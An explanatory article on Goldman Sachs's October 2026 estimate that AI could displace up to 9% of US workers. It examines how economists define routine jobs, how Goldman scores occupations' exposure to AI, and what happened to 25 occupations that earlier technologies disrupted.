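# Routine jobs in Goldman Sachs's October 2026 analysis of AI job displacement

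## What Goldman Sachs published and what counts as a routine job

Routine jobs consist mostly of tasks that follow explicit, repeatable rules. The work may be mental, like bookkeeping, or manual, like running a factory machine. These jobs have shrunk as a share of US employment for decades. In October 2026, Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, used that history as a guide to what artificial intelligence might do. He estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. He also argued that job losses would stay limited while the economy was healthy and speed up when it slowed.

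### The October note

Briggs co-leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs Research, which analyzes economies and markets for the bank's clients. His note came out on 22 October 2026. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in *Fortune* the same day, is the fullest English account of it.

Goldman forecasts that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies. Briggs used the record of earlier technologies to estimate that, if that forecast came true, up to 9% of workers would lose their current jobs during the transition. Slower hiring would hold employment down by a further 3%. The "one in 11" figure in headlines covers only the 9%.

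Briggs had already given the 9% figure in June on Goldman Sachs's podcast *Exchanges*, where he said it meant 15 million US workers over ten years. He expected new jobs to absorb these workers in the long run, and he thought the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point in any single year if the losses came gradually. Spread evenly, the losses would be 1.5 million jobs a year, compared with the about 29 million that, by his count, normally disappear each year.

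Briggs's October argument about timing puts that condition in doubt. He wrote that disruption from automation is "limited when the overall economy is healthy but accelerates during cyclical slowdowns". Companies tend to automate and cut labor costs when business weakens, so a slowdown would bring AI job losses forward, and those losses would deepen the slowdown. If he is right, the 15 million would not leave their jobs at an even pace, and the podcast's reassuring arithmetic would fail during slowdowns, when it matters most.

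Goldman economists had made similar arguments before. In October 2025, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei of the bank's US team wrote that the full effect of AI on jobs might not show until a recession. They cited a common explanation, that companies use recessions to restructure and lay off people in their less productive areas. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on another Goldman study, of how displaced workers fare in the long term, which also found that firms cut routine jobs disproportionately in downturns. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank's economists forecast 2.4% growth in 2027 and no recession, and expect AI's larger effects on employment in later years.

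Neither the October note nor a summary of it by Goldman appears to be openly available, so readers who are not clients depend on the press. The bank does post some of its research, and Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, links to a public copy of an August 2026 note. The most detailed account of the October note's statistics is Zhao's (赵) Chinese article *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Zhao worked from a summary by a channel that circulates trading-desk research, so the account is second-hand, and it omits the evidence on routine jobs. The public knows about that part of the note from Lichtenberg, who quotes Briggs at some length and reproduces his chart.

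### A chart of the past

The chart shows the share of Americans in routine jobs over several decades. Lichtenberg gives clerks, secretaries, factory machine operators and mechanics as examples. The share holds steady in expansions, drops in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and does not return to its earlier level.

This is a record of past employment and does not rank occupations by future risk from AI. It includes secretaries because economists classify secretarial work as routine, and Briggs uses what happened to routine jobs as a group to argue about when firms automate. Goldman has written separately about which occupations AI threatens. An August 2025 Goldman Sachs article, drawing on work by Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong, identified occupations at higher risk. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) separates substitution, where AI does a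 task in place of a worker, from augmentation, where it makes the worker more productive and can increase employment.

Some of the press coverage encourages this confusion. Zhao describes another part of the note, a sample of 25 occupations, as the ones most vulnerable to AI, under a headline saying that photo processors and clerks face elimination. But that sample is also historical, and digital cameras caused the decline in photo processing years before AI chatbots were widely used.

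Some overlap between the old routine jobs and the new risks is still plausible. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and a guest on the same Goldman Sachs podcast as Briggs, considers tasks that are both mental and routine the most vulnerable to AI at present. He was referring to customer service and back-office work, which he estimated employs eight or nine million people in the US. He thought automating physical work would depend on large advances in robotics. On that view, a filing clerk is more vulnerable to AI at present than a mechanic, though the line in Briggs's chart includes both.

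### Routine and non-routine tasks

The economists' notion of routine work owes most to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Autor, Levy and Murnane wanted to know why demand for college graduates had risen as computers spread, and they began by asking which parts of a job a computer can do. Their unit of analysis was the task. A later update, *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013), defines a task as a piece of work that yields some output, and a skill as a worker's ability to carry out tasks.

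In the 2003 definition, a task is routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are both routine. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as a program. Autor and colleagues gave the examples of driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check. How hard people find a task has little to do with whether it is routine. Most adults can drive, and few can add a hundred long numbers without a mistake, but only the adding counts as routine.

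Crossing this distinction with the one between mental and manual work gives four cells. The occupations below are typical of each.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Bookkeepers, telephone operators | Managers, lawyers |
| **Manual** | Assembly-line workers, machine operators | Taxi drivers, janitors |

On this account, computers replace workers in both routine cells. They make managers and lawyers more productive. A lawyer with a better search tool, for example, does better research. The paper predicted no strong effect on taxi drivers or janitors.

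A small model makes the reasoning exact. In simplified notation, output *Q* depends on routine labor *R*, non-routine labor *N* and computer capital *C*:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1 − β) × *N*^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Routine labor and computers are added together in the same bracket, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. An employer will pay no more for routine labor than the equivalent computing costs. As computing gets cheaper, pay for routine tasks such as bookkeeping falls, and workers who can do either kind of work move towards the non-routine kind. Non-routine labor multiplies the bracket, so each extra unit of it produces more when there is more computing, and workers such as managers benefit from the fall in price.

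In the equation, the falling price of computing drives the decline in routine work, and recessions play no part. That price fell in good years and bad, so the equation alone would suggest a fairly smooth decline. The steps in Briggs's chart need another cause, one that makes firms put off the change and then carry it out all at once. Mericle and Mei's point about restructuring is one possible cause.

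To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data on US workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s onwards and non-routine mental work grew, chiefly in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread far, the same industries showed only small and statistically insignificant shifts. That timing supports the view that computers were the cause. The changes also occurred among both men and women and at every level of education, so they are hard to explain by more schooling or by more women joining the workforce. The evidence is still a correlation, though a carefully examined one. Autor and colleagues concede that the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers.

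The definition is dated because it is based on what a machine can do when a programmer has to spell out every step. In 2003 the authors noted that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was under development and had so far mattered little. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from examples, and they draft text and analyze problems, which is non-routine mental work. Goldman Sachs itself has named management consultants and graphic designers among the people whose work AI has begun to displace, and neither occupation is routine in the 2003 sense. The term "routine" is therefore a much poorer guide to the work AI can take over than it was for earlier computers, where it worked fairly well.

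### From tasks to whole occupations

Scoring every task in every job is laborious, and official job descriptions change slowly. Later studies that follow routine employment over several decades usually assign whole occupational groups, as defined in government statistics, to one of the four cells instead. Non-routine mental work covers managers, professionals and technicians, and routine mental work covers office, administrative and sales staff. Non-routine manual work covers service workers such as cleaners and care aides, and routine manual work covers production, construction, transport, installation, maintenance and repair.

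Mechanics count as routine because the usual classification puts the whole repair group in the routine manual cell, regardless of how much time a mechanic spends diagnosing faults. Lichtenberg does not report which classification Briggs used, but a list of routine jobs that includes mechanics, clerks and secretaries fits the usual one.

The shortcut classifies transport workers as routine, although driving in traffic was a model case of a non-routine task in 2003. A more serious problem is that counting people by occupation misses changes in the work they do within it. Autor and colleagues attributed 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998 to changes in tasks, and almost half of that came from changes within occupations. For example, a secretary who stops typing letters and starts organizing conferences still counts as a routine worker. A fall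 in the routine share is therefore good evidence that certain occupations have shrunk, but weaker evidence about how much routine work people still do.

Some studies measure routine workers as a share of employed people, others as a share of the whole population. If a recession eliminated 5% of the jobs in every occupation, routine workers would make up a smaller share of the population but the same share of employed people. So only a fall in their share of employment shows that routine jobs fared worse than other jobs. Lichtenberg's phrase for the chart, the share of Americans in routine jobs, could mean either measure.

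### Displacement, exposure and separation

Displacement is the loss of a worker's current job to technology, whether or not the worker soon finds another. Briggs's 9% is a displacement figure, not a forecast of the unemployment rate. On the podcast he spoke of the same workers as being "reallocated to new positions", a gentler phrase that covers both the job loss and the hoped-for new job.

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, not a forecast of job loss. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could automate tasks that take up 25% of all US work hours. That figure can be far larger than 9% because a firm can automate a quarter of someone's tasks and still need the person. Adoption also takes time. Zhao reports, citing the October note, that only 23% of US organizations had built AI into any of their regular work.

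A separation is any departure from a job, by layoff, dismissal or quitting. Separation figures therefore include both people who left for a better offer and people whose work a machine took over, and readers cannot distinguish the two groups from these figures alone.

The evidence on how far routine jobs are a guide to AI's effect on employment comes from several sources. Exposure scores estimate what AI could do now. The historical evidence covers employment in the 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted and the routine share of employment across past downturns. Job adverts and individual workers' records are evidence on why firms might wait for a recession to cut jobs. Goldman's 9% figure is based on statistical estimates of how many jobs were lost with each past gain in productivity. Payroll and layoff figures since 2023 are the only direct observations of AI's effect on employment,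 and they cover a period without a recession.

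## Which occupations score as most exposed to AI

An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's work that AI could do, for example 40% of a clerk's work. To calculate it, economists start with a list of the occupation's tasks, weight each task by its importance to the job, and add up the weights of the tasks they judge AI could do. Goldman Sachs economists have scored US occupations since 2023. They have changed the method several times, and the highest-scoring occupations have changed with it.

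### How Goldman built its first scores

The first scores appeared in March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. Briggs and Devesh Kodnani did the analysis using O*NET, a US government database of more than 900 occupations. O*NET describes every occupation using the same general work activities, such as processing information or scheduling work. It rates how important each activity is to the occupation and, on a seven-point scale, the level of difficulty the occupation requires.

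Briggs and Kodnani began by going through 39 work activities and picking out the 13 that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, could plausibly do. The 13 cover most desk work, including gathering and analyzing information, checking documents against rules, keeping records and scheduling. They exclude selling, negotiating and coaching.

They then set a ceiling on difficulty, assuming in their main estimate that AI could do tasks up to level 4. In O*NET's examples, completing routine paperwork is level 2, completing tax forms for a small business is level 4, and serving as benefits director of a large company is level 6. Under this assumption, AI could evaluate a complicated insurance claim but not rule on a complicated motion in court.

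The score is a weighted average:

exposure = (total weight of the activities AI can do) ÷ (total weight of all activities)

An activity's weight depends on its importance and difficulty. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, as in this invented example of a billing clerk with four activities.

| Activity | Importance | Difficulty | Weight | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
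| Processing information | 5 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Recording information | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Administrative tasks | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Settling disputes with customers | 3 | 4 | 12 | No |

AI can do activities with a combined weight of 35 out of 47, so the clerk's exposure is 74%. If O*NET had rated the information processing at difficulty 5, which is above the ceiling, the exposure would fall by about half, to 20 out of 57, or 35%.

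Briggs and Kodnani also assumed that AI could not automate any occupation in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor. They then weighted each occupation by its number of workers and estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks.

Office and administrative support had the highest score, at 46%, followed by legal work at 44% and architecture and engineering at 37%. Management scored 32%, sales 31%, and computing and mathematics 29%, a little above the average. Production scored 9%, construction 6%, and installation, maintenance and repair 4%. Farming, fishing and forestry scored 28%, the same as doctors and other healthcare practitioners, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on outdoor work.

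When the two economists assumed a much weaker AI, the exposed share of work fell from 25% to 14%. Assuming a much stronger one, able to do tasks at level 6, raised it only to 27%, presumably because the ceiling of 4 already covered most of the work under the 13 headings. Assuming that AI and robots together could do physical tasks raised the share more, to 35%. The low scores of machine operators and mechanics therefore depend heavily on the assumption about robots.

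Briggs and Kodnani converted task estimates into job estimates by assuming "for illustration" that AI would replace workers in occupations where it could do at least half of the weighted tasks, and would assist them where it could do between 10% and 49%. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7% of US workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They offered no evidence for the 50% threshold. An occupation at 49% counts as assisted and one at 51% as replaced, although AI could do nearly the same share of the work in both.

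### The August 2025 list and the January 2026 estimate

In August 2025 Briggs and Sarah Dong looked more closely at individual occupations. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) summarizes their work. They examined more than 800 occupations and considered several things that affect whether an employer would hand a task to AI, even if AI could do it:

- how repetitive the tasks are
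- how serious the consequences of AI's errors would be
- how closely the tasks connect with one another
- how much the exposed tasks are worth compared with the going wage

Goldman Sachs judged the following occupations to be at the highest and lowest risk. The summary does not rank or score the occupations within each column.

| Highest risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | Air traffic controllers |
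| Accountants and auditors | Chief executives |
| Legal and administrative assistants | Radiologists |
| Customer service representatives | Pharmacists |
| Telemarketers | Residential advisors |
| Proofreaders and copy editors | Photographers |
| Credit analysts | Members of the clergy |

Radiologists and air traffic controllers spend much of their time interpreting what is on a screen, which AI can often do well, but they are probably rated low-risk because their mistakes can kill people. The low-risk rating for photographers is harder to explain, since AI image generators were already in wide use.

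Briggs and Dong estimated that if companies across the economy adopted the uses of AI that existed at the time, 2.5% of US employment would be at risk. Their main estimate of displacement under wide adoption was 6% to 7%, and other assumptions gave estimates from 3% to 14%.

The pair returned to the subject in January 2026 with *How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?* They estimated that AI could automate 25% of all US work hours and would displace 6% to 7% of jobs (Edwards, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, 2026). AEI's *Don’t Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) notes that the 25% repeats an earlier estimate. It matches the quarter of work tasks in the 2023 note. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs also repeated the 2023 note's global figure of 300 million exposed jobs.

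These totals stayed the same between 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved enormously. They make more sense as a judgment about generative AI's eventual reach than as a measurement of what it can do in a particular year. AEI, a Washington think tank, says Goldman means AI that automates specific processes inside firms. The estimate would not cover an AI that could replace people at everything.

### Substitution and augmentation

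The 2023 note distinguished jobs AI could replace from jobs it could augment only by whether AI could do half of their tasks. In April 2026, Elsie Peng, another Goldman economist, tried to improve on this by combining the bank's existing displacement score with a complementarity index from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Complementarity is the extent to which AI can take over some tasks in a job while the rest still need human judgment, creativity or skill with people.

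Two occupations with similar exposure to AI can have very different augmentation scores. Goldman Sachs gives the example of customer service representatives and interior designers. AI can do parts of both jobs, but designers score higher because their tasks are less structured and they more often have to visit a site.

Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors face the highest risk of substitution. Billing clerks are also among the most exposed. *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month*, on the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, places customer service and data entry staff close behind the top three. The occupations with the most potential for augmentation include education workers, judges and construction managers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, adds lawyers and physicians to this group. Goldman shows the scores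 in charts, so the 2023 percentages for broad groups are still the easiest numbers to use for comparing kinds of work.

In 2023, Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to replace workers mainly in legal and administrative fields. By 2026, Peng counted lawyers among the people AI would help. Legal assistants, however, were on the August 2025 list of occupations at the highest risk. An average for the whole legal field hides this difference between lawyers and their support staff.

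A high augmentation score does not guarantee that an occupation will grow. If AI makes every interior designer 10% more productive, a firm with the same number of commissions needs about 9% fewer designers. It will employ more of them only if lower prices bring in over 10% more work. Peng acknowledges both possibilities. Goldman compares job growth of this kind to the Jevons paradox, named for the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Peng estimated that augmentation had added jobs over the previous year, though fewer than substitution had removed.

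### How far exposed jobs are routine jobs

The table compares the usual classification of routine jobs with Goldman's findings. The percentages are the 2023 scores for each occupation's group.

| Occupations | Routine? | Exposed to AI? | Score of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clerks, data entry staff | Yes, mental | Yes, with a high risk of substitution | 46% |
| Computer programmers | No | Yes, on the August 2025 high-risk list | 29% |
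| Machine operators | Yes, manual | Little | 9% |
| Mechanics | Yes, manual | Little | 4% |
| Cleaners | No | Little | 1% |

In the 2023 scores, exposure depends much more on whether work is mental or manual than on whether it is routine. The four routine manual groups (production, transport, construction and repair) all scored 11% or less. Every group of managers and professionals scored at least 26%, although their work is non-routine. Goldman's rule on physical work produced part of this gap, but language models also work mainly with text, code and images, which are not enough for manual tasks such as repairing an engine.

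Briggs's historical comparison uses a chart of the routine share, which combines clerks with machine operators and mechanics. Language models threaten clerks' jobs but for now barely affect the other two groups. They also threaten the jobs of programmers and accountants, which the usual classification doesn't count as routine. If AI affected employment as these scores suggest, some of the losses would not appear in Briggs's chart.

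Peng's ranking fits the history better because the occupations she found most at risk of substitution are all office and administrative jobs, which are routine mental work: telephone operators, claims clerks, bill collectors, billing clerks, data entry staff and customer service representatives. The August 2025 list mixes routine occupations (administrative assistants, customer service representatives and telemarketers) with non-routine ones (accountants, credit analysts and programmers).

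However, routine jobs score high on substitution partly because of how the scores are calculated. Briggs and Dong treated repetitive tasks as a sign of risk, and in Peng's framework unstructured tasks raise the augmentation score. Both approaches are based on the assumption that structured, repetitive work is easier to replace, so the rankings are weak evidence that AI will follow the pattern of earlier automation.

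Zhao's list of the 25 occupations in the October note's historical sample also includes telephone operators, bill collectors, data entry staff and proofreaders. AI may continue a decline in these jobs that earlier technology began.

Acemoglu also considers routine mental work the most vulnerable, though he reached that view without a scoring system. On the Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, he counted eight or nine million customer service and back-office workers. That is about 5% of the US workforce, if Briggs's 15 million workers are 9% of it. Acemoglu expected net job losses over the next five years to be smaller, at "less than two to four percent".

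Acemoglu calls a task routine if it involves similar things each time and needs little innovation, judgment or intense social interaction. His definition is broader than that of Autor and colleagues, who asked whether a programmer could write out the rules for a task. Customer service is routine under Acemoglu's definition because it is predictable. No programmer could have written complete rules for calming an angry customer, but many such conversations are similar, and a language model can learn from examples of them.

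Programmers are also less of an exception under this definition. Acemoglu said that parts of coding had become "quite routinized", and he expected AI to affect software work earlier than most other fields. Automating physical tasks, which he estimated make up about half of the work in the US economy, would require better robots. Automating jobs that depend on judgment, such as middle management, would require better AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and applications built on them. For jobs that involve a lot of social contact, customers would also have to accept dealing with a machine.

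### Measures from outside Goldman

Other researchers have measured exposure in different units and reached different totals from Goldman's. The Iceberg Index, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, expresses exposure as a share of the value of wages. American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market, Assessing the Evidence* reports that exposure amounted to 2.2% of wage value, or about $211 billion, in occupations where AI use is already concentrated, such as software engineering and data science. It also reports that AI's technical capability in administrative, financial and professional work amounted to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

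The Forum, a US think tank, adds the two results, describes the sum as roughly 14% of occupational tasks, and concludes that the MIT team expects a smaller effect than Goldman's 25% implies. That comparison is shaky because it treats a share of wages as a share of tasks. If poorly paid clerks do much of the exposed work, that work will make up a smaller share of wages than of tasks.

The MIT team and the Goldman economists also both found a lot of exposure in offices, including among professionals, and found that AI's current uses covered much less work than its potential ones. Goldman's figure for current uses in August 2025, 2.5% of employment, is close to MIT's 2.2% of wages, though the similarity may be a coincidence. The MIT results also suggest that AI use began among programmers and other technical staff, whose work is not routine in the 2003 sense, while much of its potential is in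 administrative work, which is routine in that sense.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, used data from OpenAI to assess whether ChatGPT would cut the time a task takes by at least half, then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. This is a clearer question than how difficult a task is on a seven-point scale. But a person who does a task in half the time is still doing it, so the measure reflects AI's usefulness to workers more than its ability to replace them.

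Newer measures record where people actually use AI. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, cites new data from Microsoft, the AI company Anthropic and the financial technology company Ramp. Apollo's analysts count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 on Anthropic's Economic Index. Usage data avoid guesswork about what AI might be able to do, but heavy use can mean that AI is helping workers or replacing them. A lawyer who consults AI all day may have a high score and a secure job. Low scores can also mislead, because a call center whose jobs are at risk may not have bought an AI system yet.

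### From exposure to job loss

Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who appeared on the same podcast as Acemoglu, described three conditions that must be met before AI changes anyone's job. The AI must be able to do the task when it has all the right information. Someone must give it that information, which can be difficult. For example, a system that checks patients in at a doctor's office needs access to private medical records if patients want advice. The system must also be cheap enough to be worth using, and Thompson said his laboratory's research had found that in many cases it might not be. Exposure scores mostly measure the first condition.

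The cost of automation varies a great deal between occupations. Describing a June 2026 Goldman report in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, Bu (卜) writes that AI coding agents were already cheaper than human developers, while AI faced more obstacles in other kinds of work. Goldman's economists expected falling prices for AI computation to make automation profitable in more jobs. If so, an occupation could become more vulnerable even if AI's abilities didn't change.

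Companies may be slow to automate even when it would be profitable. Thompson expected large businesses to automate before small ones, and many less valuable uses to come much later or never. He recalled that in the 1980s people identified many routine tasks computers could in principle do, and that firms have automated only a fraction of them. Acemoglu thought adoption was slow because most large employers lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications. Software was an exception because its workers knew enough about AI to write good instructions and check the results.

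The effect of AI on an occupation also depends on which part of the work it takes over. Thompson, who has worked with the economist David Autor on this question, compared taxi drivers and proofreaders. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading. Fewer people could do the work that remained, and they earned more. Two occupations with an exposure of 40% could therefore see opposite changes in pay and employment.

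An occupation's exposure score is the same for trainees and experienced workers, but some workers may be much more vulnerable than others. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, while experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

So far, exposure has been a weak predictor of what happens to an occupation as a whole. According to 凤凰网's *华尔街投行巨头揭露AI正悄悄吃掉这些岗位* (2026), a Chinese report on a Goldman study from August 2026, an exposure of 10% was associated with annual hiring growth only 0.1 percentage point slower in the United States, France and Canada. For entry-level workers in the US, the difference was more than 0.2 points.

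Exposure scores also don't show when jobs will be lost. A billing clerk's score is the same in a boom and in a recession, because the tasks and the technology are the same. The rankings are therefore not evidence for Briggs's claim that most losses will come in a downturn. That claim is based on how firms behaved in the past.

Thompson described AI as "becoming capable very quickly", so a ranking based on what it can do may soon be out of date. One way to track this progress is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

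Briggs and Dong drew up their list two months before that test appeared, when the best AI agents would have failed nearly all of its projects. The test covers only work that a freelancer can deliver online, so a better result would have little bearing on mechanics or machine operators. A much better result would be a large change for people who do such work at a computer, but it would hardly affect their scores under Goldman's 2023 method. That method counts a task as one that AI either can or cannot do, and raising the difficulty ceiling from 4 to 6 added only two percentage points to the exposed share of work. The score leaves out how often AI can finish a whole project to a professional standard, which an employer would want to know before cutting a job.

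## What happened to 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted

To see how quickly an occupation shrinks once a technology can do much of its work, Briggs looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. On average, these occupations lost about a quarter of their jobs in the five years after the disruption, and they lost more when national unemployment was rising.

### The occupations and what hit them

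Zhao prints the whole list. The table groups it by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Occupations | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Records and orders | File clerks, order clerks, payroll clerks, shipping clerks, data entry workers, bookkeepers, bill collectors, insurance underwriters | Electronic document systems (file clerks), accounting software (bookkeepers), digital data capture (data entry) |
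| Typing and office machines | Typists and word processors, computer operators, office machine operators | Personal computers (typists) |
| Calls, mail and dispatch | Telephone operators, mail sorters, dispatchers | Automated phone systems (operators) |
| Printing | Proofreaders, typesetting operators, prepress technicians, binders | Spelling and grammar checkers (proofreaders), desktop publishing (typesetters) |
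| Serving customers | Bank tellers, cashiers, travel agents | Cash machines and mobile banking (tellers), self-checkout (cashiers), online booking (travel agents) |
| Other | Photo processors, movie projectionists, longshoremen, meter readers | Digital photography (photo processors), remote smart meters (meter readers) |

Zhao names the technology for only six of the 25: photo processors, proofreaders, file clerks, meter readers, travel agents and bank tellers. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) covers bookkeeping, typesetting and telephone work, and a 2022 study by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics covers typists, data entry and cashiers. Shipping containers probably disrupted the work of longshoremen, and digital projectors that of projectionists.

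Nearly all of these 25 jobs count as routine under the usual classification. The clearest exception is insurance underwriters, who count as professionals. But the sample is skewed toward office jobs, which make up most of the list, and it includes no mechanics and no factory machine operators outside printing and photo processing. It therefore looks closer to the work that language models can do than the routine jobs in Briggs's chart are.

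The 25 must be occupations "that past technology upended", as Lichtenberg describes them, and not the occupations most vulnerable to AI, as Zhao does, because Briggs measured employment over the five years after each shock and ChatGPT was less than four years old when the note came out. The confusion may come from Goldman's remark, which Zhao also reports, that the sample is close to an upper limit for the jobs AI affects most. Goldman was using past disruptions to estimate how bad a severe new one might be.

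### How the jobs disappeared

Employment in the 25 occupations fell by an average of about 25% over five years. Photo processors had the largest fall, nearly 60%, as digital cameras replaced film.

An occupation can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. Briggs compared the two:

- The annual hiring rate fell in 13 of the 25 occupations, by 0.7 percentage points on average.
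- The annual separation rate rose in 19 of them, by 3.8 points on average.
- In 17 of them, the decline owed more to separations than to hiring.

These figures are roughly consistent. Employment in an occupation grows each year by its hiring rate minus its separation rate. If a previously stable occupation's hiring rate fell by 0.7 percentage points and its separation rate rose by 3.8, it would shrink by 4.5% a year, or about 21% over five years, which is not far short of the 25% average. The match is inexact because the two averages may cover different occupations and some of the 25 occupations were probably shrinking already.

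Goldman concluded that layoffs attributed to AI would be a better early signal of displacement than companies' hiring plans. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because separations also include people who quit, and a typist who sees no future in typing may quit before being laid off. The figures are still evidence against the idea that firms shrink an occupation mostly by not replacing people who would have left anyway. If that were the case, hiring would have fallen and the separation rate would have stayed about the same.

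The fall in employment is also weak evidence of what happened to the workers. Bessen points out that desktop publishing led to fewer typographers but more graphic designers, and automated phone systems to fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists. Some workers may have moved from a shrinking occupation to a related one that was growing, though the new jobs needed different skills.

### Larger losses when unemployment rises

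Most important for Briggs's argument, employment in the disrupted occupations fell by about an extra 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose during the five years.

The unemployment rate rose by about 2 percentage points after the 2001 recession began and by about 5 after the next recession began in December 2007. By Goldman's estimate, a disrupted occupation would have lost an extra 8% of its jobs from the first rise and an extra 20% from the second.

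Adding these losses to the 25% would count some recession losses twice, because that figure is an average over 25 five-year periods, some of which included downturns. The right starting point is the loss in a period when unemployment did not rise, which must be lower than 25% if unemployment rose on average across the sample. As an illustration, if the average rise were 1 point, the loss with no rise would be 21%.

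| Rise in unemployment | Extra loss | Wrong total, starting from 25% | Total if the average rise was 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 points | 8% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 points | 20% | 45% | 41% |

The gap between the two recessions is 12% of jobs whatever the starting point, so that comparison is safer than either total.

Even the 12% depends on how Goldman measured the rise in unemployment. The increases of 2 and 5 points are from the start of each recession to the later peak in unemployment. Five years after the start, unemployment was less than half a point higher for the 2001 recession and still about 3 points higher for the one that began in December 2007. If Goldman compared the beginning and end of each five-year period, the extra losses would be under 2% and about 12%.

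Any occupation also normally loses some jobs when unemployment rises. If the size of the workforce doesn't change, a one-point rise in unemployment means that about 1% fewer people have jobs. The disrupted occupations lost about 4%, so perhaps three quarters of the effect needs another explanation. Automation could explain some of it, but so could the fact that some of these occupations lose jobs in every recession. Longshoremen and shipping clerks have less work when trade falls, and travel agents have fewer customers, even without new technology. To separate the two explanations, Briggs would need to compare the 25 with similar occupations that no new technology had disrupted, but Zhao reports no such comparison.

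The sample is also effectively smaller than 25. Personal computers and the internet changed many kinds of office work at about the same time, so several of the occupations probably went through the same recessions. An estimate of this kind may depend heavily on what happened in two or three downturns.

### Why 25% is an upper range

Goldman chose these occupations because technology had badly affected them. The sample is therefore useful for estimating how fast such an occupation can shrink, but it can't show how often that happens.

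The Bureau of Labor Statistics study followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018, when total jobs grew by 17%. About 15% of the occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Goldman's average decline was a quarter in five years, which would come to 44% over a decade at the same pace. Only 79 occupations in the study, which held about 7% of all jobs in 1999, shrank by 30% or more per decade.

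Ten of Goldman's 25 appear in the study's table of the occupations that lost the most jobs.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1999 | Jobs in 2018 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 51,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Computer operators | 199,000 | 35,000 | 83% |
| Typists and word processors | 271,000 | 53,000 | 80% |
| Photo processors | 76,000 | 17,000 | 78% |
| Prepress technicians | 109,000 | 30,000 | 73% |
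| Data entry workers | 520,000 | 175,000 | 66% |
| File clerks | 267,000 | 110,000 | 59% |
| Order clerks | 376,000 | 159,000 | 58% |
| Postal mail sorters | 235,000 | 104,000 | 56% |
| Office machine operators | 101,000 | 49,000 | 52% |

Total employment in these ten occupations fell from 2.2 million to about 740,000, a drop of 67% in 19 years. That is equivalent to 25% every five years, the same as Goldman's average. A 25% decline over five years is therefore believable, since some occupations have sustained that pace for almost two decades. But these ten had some of the heaviest job losses in the whole economy. The number of cashiers, who are also on Goldman's list, grew by 9% between 1999 and 2009 and by another 3% between 2008 and 2018.

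If jobs in the ten worst-hit occupations fell by an average of 25% every five years, the average decline for all 25 should have been smaller, unless Goldman's five-year periods covered years of unusually fast decline. In photo processing, for example, jobs fell by an average of 33% every five years between 1999 and 2018, but by nearly 60% in the five years Goldman chose.

The starting date is therefore important, and Zhao does not explain how Briggs chose it. The shock to typists is much harder to date than the arrival of digital cameras, because personal computers began spreading in the early 1980s and typing jobs were still disappearing in 2018. If Briggs started counting from the year employment began to fall, every occupation would necessarily show a loss.

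### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers are also on Goldman's list, although economists often cite them as an example of automation that did not destroy jobs. US banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits.

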